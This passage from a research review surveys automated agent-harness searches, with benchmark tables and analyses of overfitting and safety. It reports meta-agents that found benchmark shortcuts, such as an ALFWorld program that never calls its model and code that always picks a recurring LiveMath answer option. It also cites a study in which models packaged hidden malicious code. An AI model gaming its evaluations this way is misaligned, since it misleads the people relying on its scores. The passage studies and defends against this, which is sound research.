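On average, the systems trail self-consistency by 3 to 12 points, and only DyLAN beats a single chain-of-thought call. The researchers put the extra cost at up to about ten times, but in their data three of the systems cost less than self-consistency, while Meta Agent Search cost 18 times as much on GPQA-Diamond. These figures include the cost of the search, spread over only 166 to 268 test questions per benchmark. AFlow and Meta Agent Search would cost less per question if used on more questions, but MAS-Zero would not, because it repeats its search for every question.

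The exception is HLE-Maths, where five of the six systems beat the vote. MAS-Zero beat it by 4.3 points at eleven times the price, and MAS-Orchestra by 3.7 points at 1.3 times the price. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% and the vote 26.2%, at almost the same cost. That result comes from a single run, and much of the lead may come from an operator that let MaAS run Python on this benchmark.

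The comparison puts some of the systems at a disadvantage. AFlow had only operators that write or combine text, and the missing operators that run code probably produced much of its original lead. With GPT-5, Meta Agent Search had 5 to 15 rounds instead of 30 on three of the benchmarks. The baselines also had a small advantage, because the table gives the best score for each. With GPT-5, repeated runs of the vote differed by about a point, so the small gaps on GPQA-Diamond mean little, but an advantage of that size can't explain gaps of 15 to 30 points on SWE-Bench Lite.

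How the systems behaved helps explain the results. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows generated three answers to the same question and combined them, which is nearly the same as self-consistency with two fewer samples. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately more than 90% of the time, so they had nothing to discuss. Replacing DyLAN's experts with four generic assistants raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 53.4% to 54.4%. In MAS-Zero, the verifier chose an answer from the five rounds of new designs less than 15% of the time, although the system ran all five for every question.

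The inventors of Meta Agent Search confirmed in correspondence with the researchers that the original ARC result was the highest score any candidate got on the test puzzles, so it is probably too high.

### When should several agents help?

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing a question among copies of one model. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has read and worked out, and $M$ the messages that agents pass to one another. The agents write $M$ on the basis of $C$, so a result called the data processing inequality applies:

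$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Messages can't add information about the answer, though they can lose some. Someone who has $C$ could write the same messages and answer from those, so the lowest possible error rate with $C$ is never higher than with $M$.

The argument is valid for an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long texts, so a short message that leaves out distractions may be more useful to them than the full text. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain no outside information, such as a search result.

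In one set of experiments, four models answered questions that require combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens per question, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best of five hand-made team designs, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

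*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* includes a dataset built to favour systems with several agents. Each of its 588 test questions gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The model must work out which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. A separate agent could handle each investor in parallel, using only a small part of the data.

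The automatic systems mostly failed to use this opportunity. Self-consistency with GPT-5 scored 57.0%. AFlow scored 56.9% at nearly twice the cost, and Meta Agent Search, limited to 10 rounds with GPT-5, scored 20.2%. DyLAN beat self-consistency by 4.3 points at 2.5 times the cost, and MAS-Orchestra beat it by 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost.

A design the researchers wrote by hand scored 96.5% and cost $555, compared with $478 for the vote. In this design, one agent turns the question into a structured outline. Python code then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent looks up the relevant prices and another does the calculation. Finally, code compares the results. With GPT-OSS-120B, the same design raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the vote's cost. With GPT-4o it hardly helped, because the model still got too many lookups and calculations wrong.

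The people who wrote this design also wrote the program that generates the questions, so they knew exactly which steps were necessary. Some of the gain may also come from letting code make the final comparison rather than from having several agents. Still, a far better design existed at a similar price, and Meta Agent Search could have written it in Python, so the scores on this dataset were low because the searches failed to find a good design.

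*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for automatic design. The system splits a task into small parts, gives each part to an agent whose description fits it, and specifies in advance what each part should deliver. If a result falls short, the system repairs only that part, by changing the agent or splitting the work further. With the same number of turns, it beat a single agent by 7% to 12%. The team built its benchmark, BRAID, from tasks that a single agent can't solve effectively, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

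### Harness searches at a matched budget

Searches over whole harnesses give the meta-agent far more information than the older methods, so they might be expected to do better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this in July 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark on which Meta-Harness and AHE had reported gains. They started from a harness with a single shell tool and gave each of four methods five attempts per task:

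- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the initial harness.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the harness, but each new attempt begins with a summary of the previous one.
- *Harness evolution* runs AHE, which tries each of five successive harnesses once on every task.
- *Harness scaling* gives every task its own harness and revises it after each attempt.

The executors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and each also served as its own meta-agent. The table gives the average success rate across the three models, in percent. The first column covers runs without access to test results, so in parallel sampling the model itself picks the best of its five attempts. The "any of five" column counts a task as solved if at least one attempt passed its tests.

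| Method | Without tests | With tests, one attempt | With tests, any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the evolved harness did no better than the one it started from, while five plain attempts gained about 4 points. Some of these differences could be noise. Liu and Han found that rerunning an agent changes the outcome of about 13% of hard software tasks. If Terminal-Bench is similar, the standard error of a difference in the first column is about 1.6 points. Parallel sampling's lead over the evolved harness is then about three standard errors, but its lead over harness scaling is too small to distinguish from noise.

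The middle column, for one attempt, exaggerates the gap. Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick out a successful attempt, so its 82.0% is actually a best-of-five score, while the evolved harness's 69.7% is a single-attempt success rate. When both methods are scored on whether any of five attempts succeeds, the gap shrinks to 3 points and comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. With the two larger models, both methods score about 86%.

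So harness evolution still has no advantage over plain repetition, even though the budget doesn't count the work of editing the harness. The success rate on a single attempt rose by no more than 2 points, which suggests that the new harnesses weren't much better than the old one. Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help. With tests, harness evolution solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling. Harness scaling was highest at 94.4%, barely ahead of sequential refinement at 93.1%.

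A reusable harness could still be useful if it worked on tasks the search had never seen, because those tasks would then not need five attempts or a test. Wang and colleagues checked this by running harness evolution on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose the best harness, and testing it on the remaining 34.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
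| Initial | 63.3 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| Evolved | 64.5 | 72.1 | 53.0 | 63.2 |

The average gain was zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfits its tasks, and the edits they found are consistent with this. The meta-agent often wrote sensible general rules, such as copying fragile files before changing them. But when it revised the harness for a single task, it mostly recorded facts about that task, such as which version of a program to install. A competent agent could usually find these facts within one attempt, so recording them saved time but rarely made an unsolved task solvable.

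The test is good evidence against large, easy gains on this benchmark, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the average gain has a standard error of around 2.5 points by the same rough method, so the test could have missed a real gain of 4 or 5 points. The search was also smaller than the original AHE search, which had ten rounds with at least two attempts per task.

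### Why might the harness matter so little?

Wang and colleagues mention that current models may not be good enough at revising harnesses, or that developers may have already trained them for Terminal-Bench. Their other two explanations are that scores are already high, so the remaining failures may come from the model, and that a shell with a basic prompt is enough for most tasks the model can solve.

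Liu and Han's October 2026 study supports the last explanation. They ran seven models, from small open Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in three human-written harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent has only a shell. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they tested one small model, which solved 20, 20 and 19 of 50 tasks in the three harnesses.

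Their main tests used SWE-bench Verified, with repeated runs as the baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching to another harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the old harness. Switching to another model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

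Some models were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. It didn't ask the model to continue when a long reply reached the length limit, and raising the limit seemed to recover some of the lost tasks. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A search that tunes a harness for one model could exploit such effects.

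The harnesses differed more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. One reason is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, taking 141 steps per task compared with Claude Code's 104.

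Equal budgets can change a ranking. In one run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses solved about 83% of tasks. Liu and Han then counted every attempt that had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Under that limit, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The harnesses that wrote less scored higher. The agents didn't know about the limit, so they couldn't shorten their output to fit it.

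All three harnesses are general-purpose, so a specialised one might still do better, even though their scores are similar. HarnessFlow's specialised harness beat both Claude Code and Codex on the same benchmark, but those experiments had no baseline that used the search's budget for repeated attempts.

### Long games, where revising the harness paid off

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a search might do better on unfamiliar tasks that are hard for current agents and give detailed feedback, so they turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, capped slightly above 100%. An agent that needs 40 actions where a human needs 20 scores 25%.

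The agents played 25 games with up to 2,000 actions each. All versions in the next table build on VISTA, a harness made for these games. The first keeps the harness fixed, the second lets the agent keep notes, and the third also lets it write its own tools, skills (reusable instructions) and automatic rules.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
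| Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, tools, skills and rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the full version scored higher than the fixed one on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The agents used their own tools heavily. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misjudged their size and couldn't compare them reliably by eye. With notes alone, it spent more than 1,300 actions trying combinations on the second level and never solved it, and more attempts would have repeated the same misreading. With tools, it wrote a program that read the symbols from the pixels and compared them in every rotation and reflection, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

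The budget counts only game actions, which favours the tools because a program can search thousands of possible moves without taking an action. Thinking doesn't count towards the budget either. The fixed version also had its notes switched off, so part of the gain comes from giving an agent a memory. The executor changed its own harness mid-game, without an archive or a set of scored candidates, so the result is better evidence for letting an agent build tools while it works than for a search that compares finished designs.

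EdgeBench, where agents write programs that play games such as NetHack, is a stricter test. Both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness, and each was scored on its best result. Pausing regularly to revise the harness raised the average score over five games from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The gains varied by game. Opus improved by 17 points on NetHack, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five games.

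Harness scaling gives the cleanest comparison between terminal tasks and games because Wang and colleagues used it on both. It roughly tied with sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench and beat it by about 80% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports their view that the type of task matters, although the models and starting harnesses also changed. They didn't compare it with parallel sampling on the games. The room for improvement on the games may also be temporary, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 with Claude Opus 5.0 and notes alone.

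### Searching for a cheaper agent

A search can also aim to reach the same accuracy with a cheaper model. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (July 2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues tried this on seven routine business tasks, including checking attendance records, approving budgets and testing websites. A large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote the harness for three small models. Each search had a $20 budget, and the researchers held back 60% of the examples for the final test. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

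| Model and harness | Success (%) | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic | 89.7 | $1.735 |
| Gemma 4 26B, generic | 31.4 | $0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B, adapted | 80.2 | $0.071 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, generic | 26.9 | $0.085 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, adapted | 74.8 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, generic | 9.5 | $0.110 |
| Ministral 3 8B, adapted | 25.0 | $0.099 |

With its adapted harness, Gemma reached 89% of the large model's success rate at 4% of its cost. Yang and colleagues didn't include repeated sampling as a baseline, but extra compute can't explain these gains. Qwen's success rate nearly tripled while its cost per task fell. When finding anomalies in sensor data, Gemma's success rate rose from 5.0% to 99.4%, while its cost fell from 5.8 cents to 3.3 cents.

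In the budget approval task, for example, the generic harness offered a wide range of tools and left the planning to the model. After 23 rounds, the search found a version with a fixed step-by-step plan, fewer tools and a check that blocks the agent from sending the same message to the same person twice. Gemma's success rate rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the large model's 97.3%. The large model had worked out the procedure once, and the small model could then follow it on every request with little compute.

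This requires tasks that share a procedure. When Yang and colleagues mixed more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks, success with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The executor must also be able to carry out the steps. Even after the search, Ministral solved none of the stock-monitoring or anomaly tasks.

Yang and colleagues calculate that a $20 search pays for itself after 13 requests on average. But they ran three searches for each pair of model and task and kept the best harness, which cost $60. At Gemma's average saving, it takes about 36 requests to recover that amount. For budget approval, where the large model costs only 22 cents per request, it takes about 300. Neither figure includes the cost of the small model's extra mistakes. The large model also kept its generic harness throughout, so the study doesn't show how much a fixed plan and fewer tools could have reduced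 its cost.

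## How much of the gain carries over to new tasks?

A harness that builds one procedure into its code works well as long as new tasks follow that procedure. Its gain may survive some changes and not others, so it helps to separate four kinds of test:

- *New questions* come from the same benchmark but played no part in the search.
- A *new benchmark* has different tasks, and often different tools and scoring.
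- A *new executor* is another model running inside the same harness.
- *Changed conditions* keep the tasks but remove a regularity that comes from how people built the benchmark, such as a fixed format or an answer that keeps recurring.

Hu and colleagues tested their maths agents on new benchmarks, and their ARC agents on the same puzzles with new executors. AFlow's HumanEval workflows and Meta-Harness's maths harness were tested on new questions and new executors. HarnessFlow, DarwinX and Meta-Harness's text classifiers were tested on new questions. Meta-Harness's terminal harness was not tested on new tasks. Lin and colleagues claim "strong cross-task and cross-model generalization" for AHE, but the average gain was zero when Wang and colleagues tried it on new Terminal-Bench questions. None of these experiments changed the conditions.

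### Splitting a gain into three parts

Even a higher score on new questions doesn't show why a harness works. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) split each gain into three parts using two extra harnesses. The *scaled* harness is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls, the starting harness may get ten attempts and a vote. The *neutralised* harness is the evolved one with every detected shortcut switched off.

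Let $S$ be the score on the search set, $H_0$ the starting harness and $\hat H$ the evolved one. The part due to test-time scaling is

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scaled}}) - S(H_0)$$

the part due to overfitting is

$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$$

and the remainder, which may be real improvement, is

$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scaled}})$$

The three add up to the whole gain. A mechanism overfits if it exploits a pattern in the benchmark instead of making the agent better at the task. An AI agent does the analysis, and a person checks how that agent matched the computation and which mechanisms it removed.

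A Meta-Harness search on SWE-bench with a small executor, Qwen3-4B, raised success on 48 tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls, so the researchers allowed the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two. The extra attempt accounted for 3 tasks, or 23% of the gain. They also removed a rule that warned the executor whenever its patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. The meta-agent had inferred these limits from the search tasks, which tended to need small fixes, but a longer repair could be correct elsewhere. Removing the rule reduced the gain by another 3 tasks. The remaining 7 tasks, or 54% of the gain, came from general features such as a notice to the executor when an edit had changed nothing.

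### Results from 25 searches

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of benchmark, executor and search framework. The three frameworks were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions for the executor. The eleven executors were nine Qwen models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the meta-agent in all 25 combinations.

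The score on the search set rose significantly in 21 of the 25 settings. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra compute explained 14%, leaving a remainder of 32%. The next table gives these averages by benchmark. LiveMath consists of multiple-choice questions on research-level maths, and CREATE rewards large and varied sets of creative answers.

| Benchmark | Settings with a gain | Overfitting (%) | Extra compute (%) | Remainder (%) |
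| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The benchmarks differ so much that the overall averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings and nearly all of the overfitting. A study of software tasks alone would have found hardly any overfitting.

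On CREATE, the searches mostly found ways to ask for more answers. One Meta-Harness design made 20 calls per item. With another executor, the starting harness scored higher than the evolved one when both had the same compute. SkillOpt could edit only the instructions, so it couldn't add calls, and it produced no significant gain on this benchmark.

### Two shortcuts that new questions did not expose

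The most extreme harness came from a Meta-Harness search on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, with the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as executor. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the 50 search games rose from 0 to 100%. The final program never calls the executor. It reads the instruction with fixed text patterns, looks up where each of 47 kinds of object is likely to be, and follows recipes such as using the fridge to cool something.

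The researchers tried to make the test games different from the search games. Of the 120 test games, 75 belonged to three task types that were missing from the search set, and another 20 took place in bedrooms, which were also missing. The program still won 93.3% of the 120 games, because the simulator used the same object names and rules in both sets. The program also contained a recipe for cooling objects, although no search game required it. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark and wrote that knowledge into the code.

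Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the purpose. For someone who only wants to play ALFWorld, a free program that wins 93% of new games is an excellent result. But it could fail if the simulator changed its wording slightly, and its score is not evidence about how to help a language model plan.

LiveMath has a more obvious flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one answer choice is that another choice is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That is the right answer all 21 times, so an agent could score 60% by picking it whenever it appears, even if it got every other question wrong.

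All three frameworks found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that matches the option's text and returns that option without calling the executor. SkillOpt made the option its default answer, and AHE added an instruction about it to the system prompt. The AHE case is less clear-cut because part of its instruction is to choose the option if a stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means.

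Testing on new questions could not reveal this shortcut either, because the option also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always correct there. With the smallest executor, the Meta-Harness design got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71, a difference that its overall test score of 60% doesn't show.

### The remainder is not all real improvement

On SWE-bench, most of the gain remained after the researchers removed shortcuts and matched compute, and in three of the five settings all of it did. But two of the three harnesses from those settings did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

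Luck is a likely explanation. The two harnesses had gained only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48, and each was the best of several candidates on those same tasks. The analysis begins with a significance test, but that test compares the winner with the starting harness without correcting for this selection. The remainder therefore includes any gain from the winner's curse, as well as every shortcut that the analysis missed or could not separate from useful code, so Ding and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on real improvement.

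The pattern extends beyond SWE-bench. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on the search set in 13 of 15 settings. It was less than half as large in 8 and negative in 4. One ALFWorld harness also did worse than its starting point.

The estimate of overfitting is limited because it measures only how much worse a finished harness performs without its shortcuts. If the search had never found those shortcuts, it might have used its attempts to find a better design. The compute estimate also depends on whether the researchers combine the extra attempts by a vote or count a task as solved if any attempt passes.

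### Does a validation set prevent overfitting?

One safeguard is to choose the winning design using tasks outside the search set. Ding and colleagues did this in all 16 of their Meta-Harness settings. The meta-agent also saw each candidate's overall validation score during the search, but not the individual results.

This selection method improved the held-out score in 10 settings and lowered it in 6, compared with choosing by search score. The average improvement was 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, while CREATE scores fell slightly. In 14 of the 16 settings, the held-out gain was still below the original search-set gain.

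Validation sets probably explain most of the successes, because they can reject a candidate that suits only the search tasks. But the sets were small, with 24 tasks for SWE-bench and 18 for LiveMath. A score near 50% on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the choice between two similar harnesses is often a matter of luck. Even a large validation set would not have helped with the recurring LiveMath option, because it appears in the validation questions too.

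Validation is most useful when the right choice is to keep the original design. *VERSE* (2026) describes a search on software tasks in which the harness from round 0, before any evolution, had the best validation score. That harness and the one from the final round both scored 31.8% on new tasks. When the search had a simple verification tool, the harness from round 6 had the best validation score, and it scored 41.1% on new tasks. Each result comes from a single search.

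### Changing the benchmark instead of the questions

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, distinguish shortcuts that depend on recognising particular tasks from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. Their example of the second kind comes from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions of dollars, come directly before a table. A harness that directs the executor to look for units there would do well on every new question about these documents but could fail on documents with another layout.

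Their method, CHASE, tests for this during the search. After the meta-agent edits the harness, a second agent called the Challenger changes how the benchmark presents its tasks. It may alter file locations or the format of search results, but it must leave the questions, answers and scoring alone. If $G_{\text{rel}}$ is the harness's gain over the starting harness on the released benchmark and $G_b$ is its gain on the changed one, the loss is

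$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{rel}} - G_b$$

If fresh tasks confirm a large loss, the change goes into an archive, and later harnesses must keep their gain under it.

To measure the effect exactly, the researchers built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 bookkeeping tasks with known, removable shortcuts. The figures are percentages on 208 test tasks. HarnessEvolve, a competing method, accepts updates based partly on held-out validation.

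| Harness | Shortcuts present | Shortcuts removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on the released tasks but only 3.0 without the shortcuts, which is within the margin of error. CHASE gained less than HarnessEvolve on the released tasks but 23.1 points without the shortcuts. These tasks were built around shortcuts, so the difference should be smaller on an ordinary benchmark.

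On OfficeQA, the first CHASE harness beat the starting harness by 8.2 points on the 49 questions used during the search. When the format of the search results changed, it fell 5.1 points behind. CHASE discarded that harness and every candidate in the second round. The final harness beat the starting harness by less than a point on 76 test questions, so CHASE had mainly prevented a false gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, a formatting change cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8, while CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points. That test had only 21 tasks, and the 95% interval for CHASE's gain ran from 1.9 to 22.9 points.

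### Rules against task-specific edits

CHASE looks for shortcuts after the meta-agent has written them, whereas *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent them. Its *generalization gate* forbids any edit that names a task, a test or a private function in the code under repair. Every lesson must include a condition that the executor can check on an unfamiliar task. Advice must go into prompts or memory, while new code must perform an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package.

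The executor also reports what it found difficult about the harness, and the meta-agent uses a report only if the run's record supports it. The search edits advice and code separately, then merges the useful changes. Zhang and colleagues searched on 50 SWE-bench tasks and tested on the other 450, with GPT-5.4 as both executor and meta-agent.

| Harness | 50 search tasks (%) | 450 new tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
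| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| Gate only | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate and executor reports | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| All three parts | 66.0 | 60.4 |

The full system's gain of 8.8 points on 450 new tasks is among the best evidence that a harness search can find something reusable. The version with only the gate achieved most of that gain. Adding the executor's reports raised the search score but lowered the score on new tasks. However, each version's results appear to come from a single search, so another run might rank the versions differently. The same harness also raised the score of a new executor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 tasks.

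All 500 tasks come from the same twelve Python projects, and one of them, Django, supplies 231. The experiment therefore tested new questions from the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues later applied HarnessCompass to OfficeQA, where it scored 64.0% on the test questions, compared with 68.0% for the starting harness. The intervals extend about ten points on either side of each score, so this doesn't show that the method did harm, but the gate evidently doesn't guarantee a gain on a different kind of task.

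### Making complexity expensive

Statisticians reduce overfitting by *regularisation*, which penalises a model for being complicated. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply the idea to harness searches. In round $t$ of $T$, the meta-agent may combine at most

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\right)$$

separate edits, rounded to a whole number. If the limits are 5 and 1, the budget is 3 edits halfway through the search and 1 at the end. Early candidates can try a large change, and later ones make it easier to see which edit helped.

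A critic rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other benchmark-specific content before the executor runs them, so these edits never get an inflated score. The researchers run the unchanged starting harness several times to measure the noise in the scores. A candidate's score may not fall below the best so far by more than this noise. If the candidate improves on the current harness by more than the noise, its extra cost must stay within a limit that rises with the size of the improvement. Components that repeatedly fail to help become targets for deletion.

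In the main experiment, the search ran on 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The test used 40 new legal tasks and three new benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | New benchmarks, average | Million tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
| Search without regularisation | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
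| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |

On new legal tasks from the original benchmark, all the evolved harnesses score within half a point of one another. Larger differences appear only on the new benchmarks, where the unregularised search keeps less than one point of its gain and RRSI keeps 3.9 points. A researcher who had tested only on the legal tasks would have concluded that regularisation made no difference.

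Part of RRSI's gain may come from extra compute, because its harness uses 55% more tokens than the starting harness and the study has no compute-matched baseline. But extra compute can't explain RRSI's lead over the unregularised search, which used far more tokens.

In other experiments, a search on an engineering benchmark raised the score on another by 4.3 points, and a search on Terminal-Bench raised the SWE-bench score from 82.0% to 83.8%. The only test with a new executor, a smaller Gemini model, reused the Terminal-Bench tasks from the search. The model's score rose from 11.2% to 14.6%, or about three tasks.

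Researchers have proposed other ways to discourage narrow solutions. SkillEvoReg, described in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), hides random parts of the instructions while the executor works, so that an update can't rely on one combination of them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of search tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all five.

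### How the remedies do in someone else's test

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods. The searches used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and the test used a new benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 programming tasks from different projects. The executor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, already performed strongly with its simple starting harness. "Repaired" in the table is the share of all test runs that failed with the starting harness and succeeded with the new one, and "broken" is the reverse.

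| Harness | Success (%) | Repaired (%) | Broken (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 73.2 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| RRSI | 73.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

None of RRSI's candidates passed its own acceptance rule, so under that rule RRSI would have kept the starting harness. The researchers instead tested the candidate with the best search score. The searches were also very small. RRSI tried four candidates on ten tasks each, and Meta-Harness tried only one, whereas its inventors typically try about 60. The result is therefore weak evidence against either method at full scale.

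TransHarness did best, but the 95% interval for its 3.2-point gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the score of DeepSeek's own, more elaborate harness from 89.9% to 95.5%, but the interval for that gain also includes zero.

The repaired and broken runs help explain why strong agents are hard to improve. If the starting harness succeeds with probability $p$, and a new one repairs a fraction $r$ of the failures and breaks a fraction $q$ of the successes, the net gain is

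$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q$$

If the old harness succeeds on 73.2% of tasks, the new one raises the success rate only if the fraction of successes it breaks is less than 37% of the fraction of failures it repairs. At 90% success, the limit is 11%. Running the old harness again would also repair and break some tasks by chance, so the columns don't measure the effect of the edits alone.

TransHarness aims to cause fewer failures by not prescribing solutions. It compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, then writes a check that appears only in similar situations and prompts the executor to compare its work with the current task's requirements. When the researchers replaced these checks with fixed corrections that appeared at the same points, success fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below the starting harness's rate.

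## Can searching for a higher task score make an agent less safe?

A search can make an agent worse at handling harmful requests, permissions or private data without lowering its task score, because the score counts only the tasks that a new harness fixes or breaks. Running the search is a separate risk, because it executes dozens of programs that no person has read.

### Running unread code

Hu and colleagues thought their models were very unlikely to write overtly malicious code, but warned that the code could still do damage because of the models' limited ability or poor alignment. They ran all generated code in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. They also inspected the code by hand for harmful behaviour and put warnings in their published software.

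The container matters most during the search, because each candidate runs as soon as the meta-agent writes it. Unless a person approves every round, inspection comes too late to prevent damage from a candidate's first run.

Hu and colleagues also argue that searching in code helps safety, since people can read and audit an explicit program. El and colleagues, who studied the same method, warn that automatically generated systems are hard to audit or control before deployment.

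A reviewer who reads a design's code can see the fixed prompts, the order of the model calls, and any command that deletes files or contacts a server. Careful reading can also catch faults such as a retrieval step that isn't connected to any database. But many designs run programs that the executor writes while it works on a question, so the reviewer can't read those programs beforehand. Such a design needs to run in a container in everyday use as well as during the search.

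The amount of code to check is also growing. An early agent of about 35 lines takes a few minutes to check, but the ALFWorld harness that never called its executor had 503 lines. A search that tried 60 harnesses of that size would produce about 30,000 lines, although many would be copied from one version to the next.

A small change to a prompt or a checking step can alter an agent's behaviour a lot, so reviewers can't save much time by looking only at large edits. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared differences in harnesses' code with differences in their scores and found essentially no correlation.

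Language models could review some of the code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When told to check whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0%. So a model is nearly useless as a safeguard unless it is asked to look for danger, and even then this one missed about three samples in ten. Every sample was malicious, so the test doesn't show how often the models would have rejected harmless code. Newer models may well do better.

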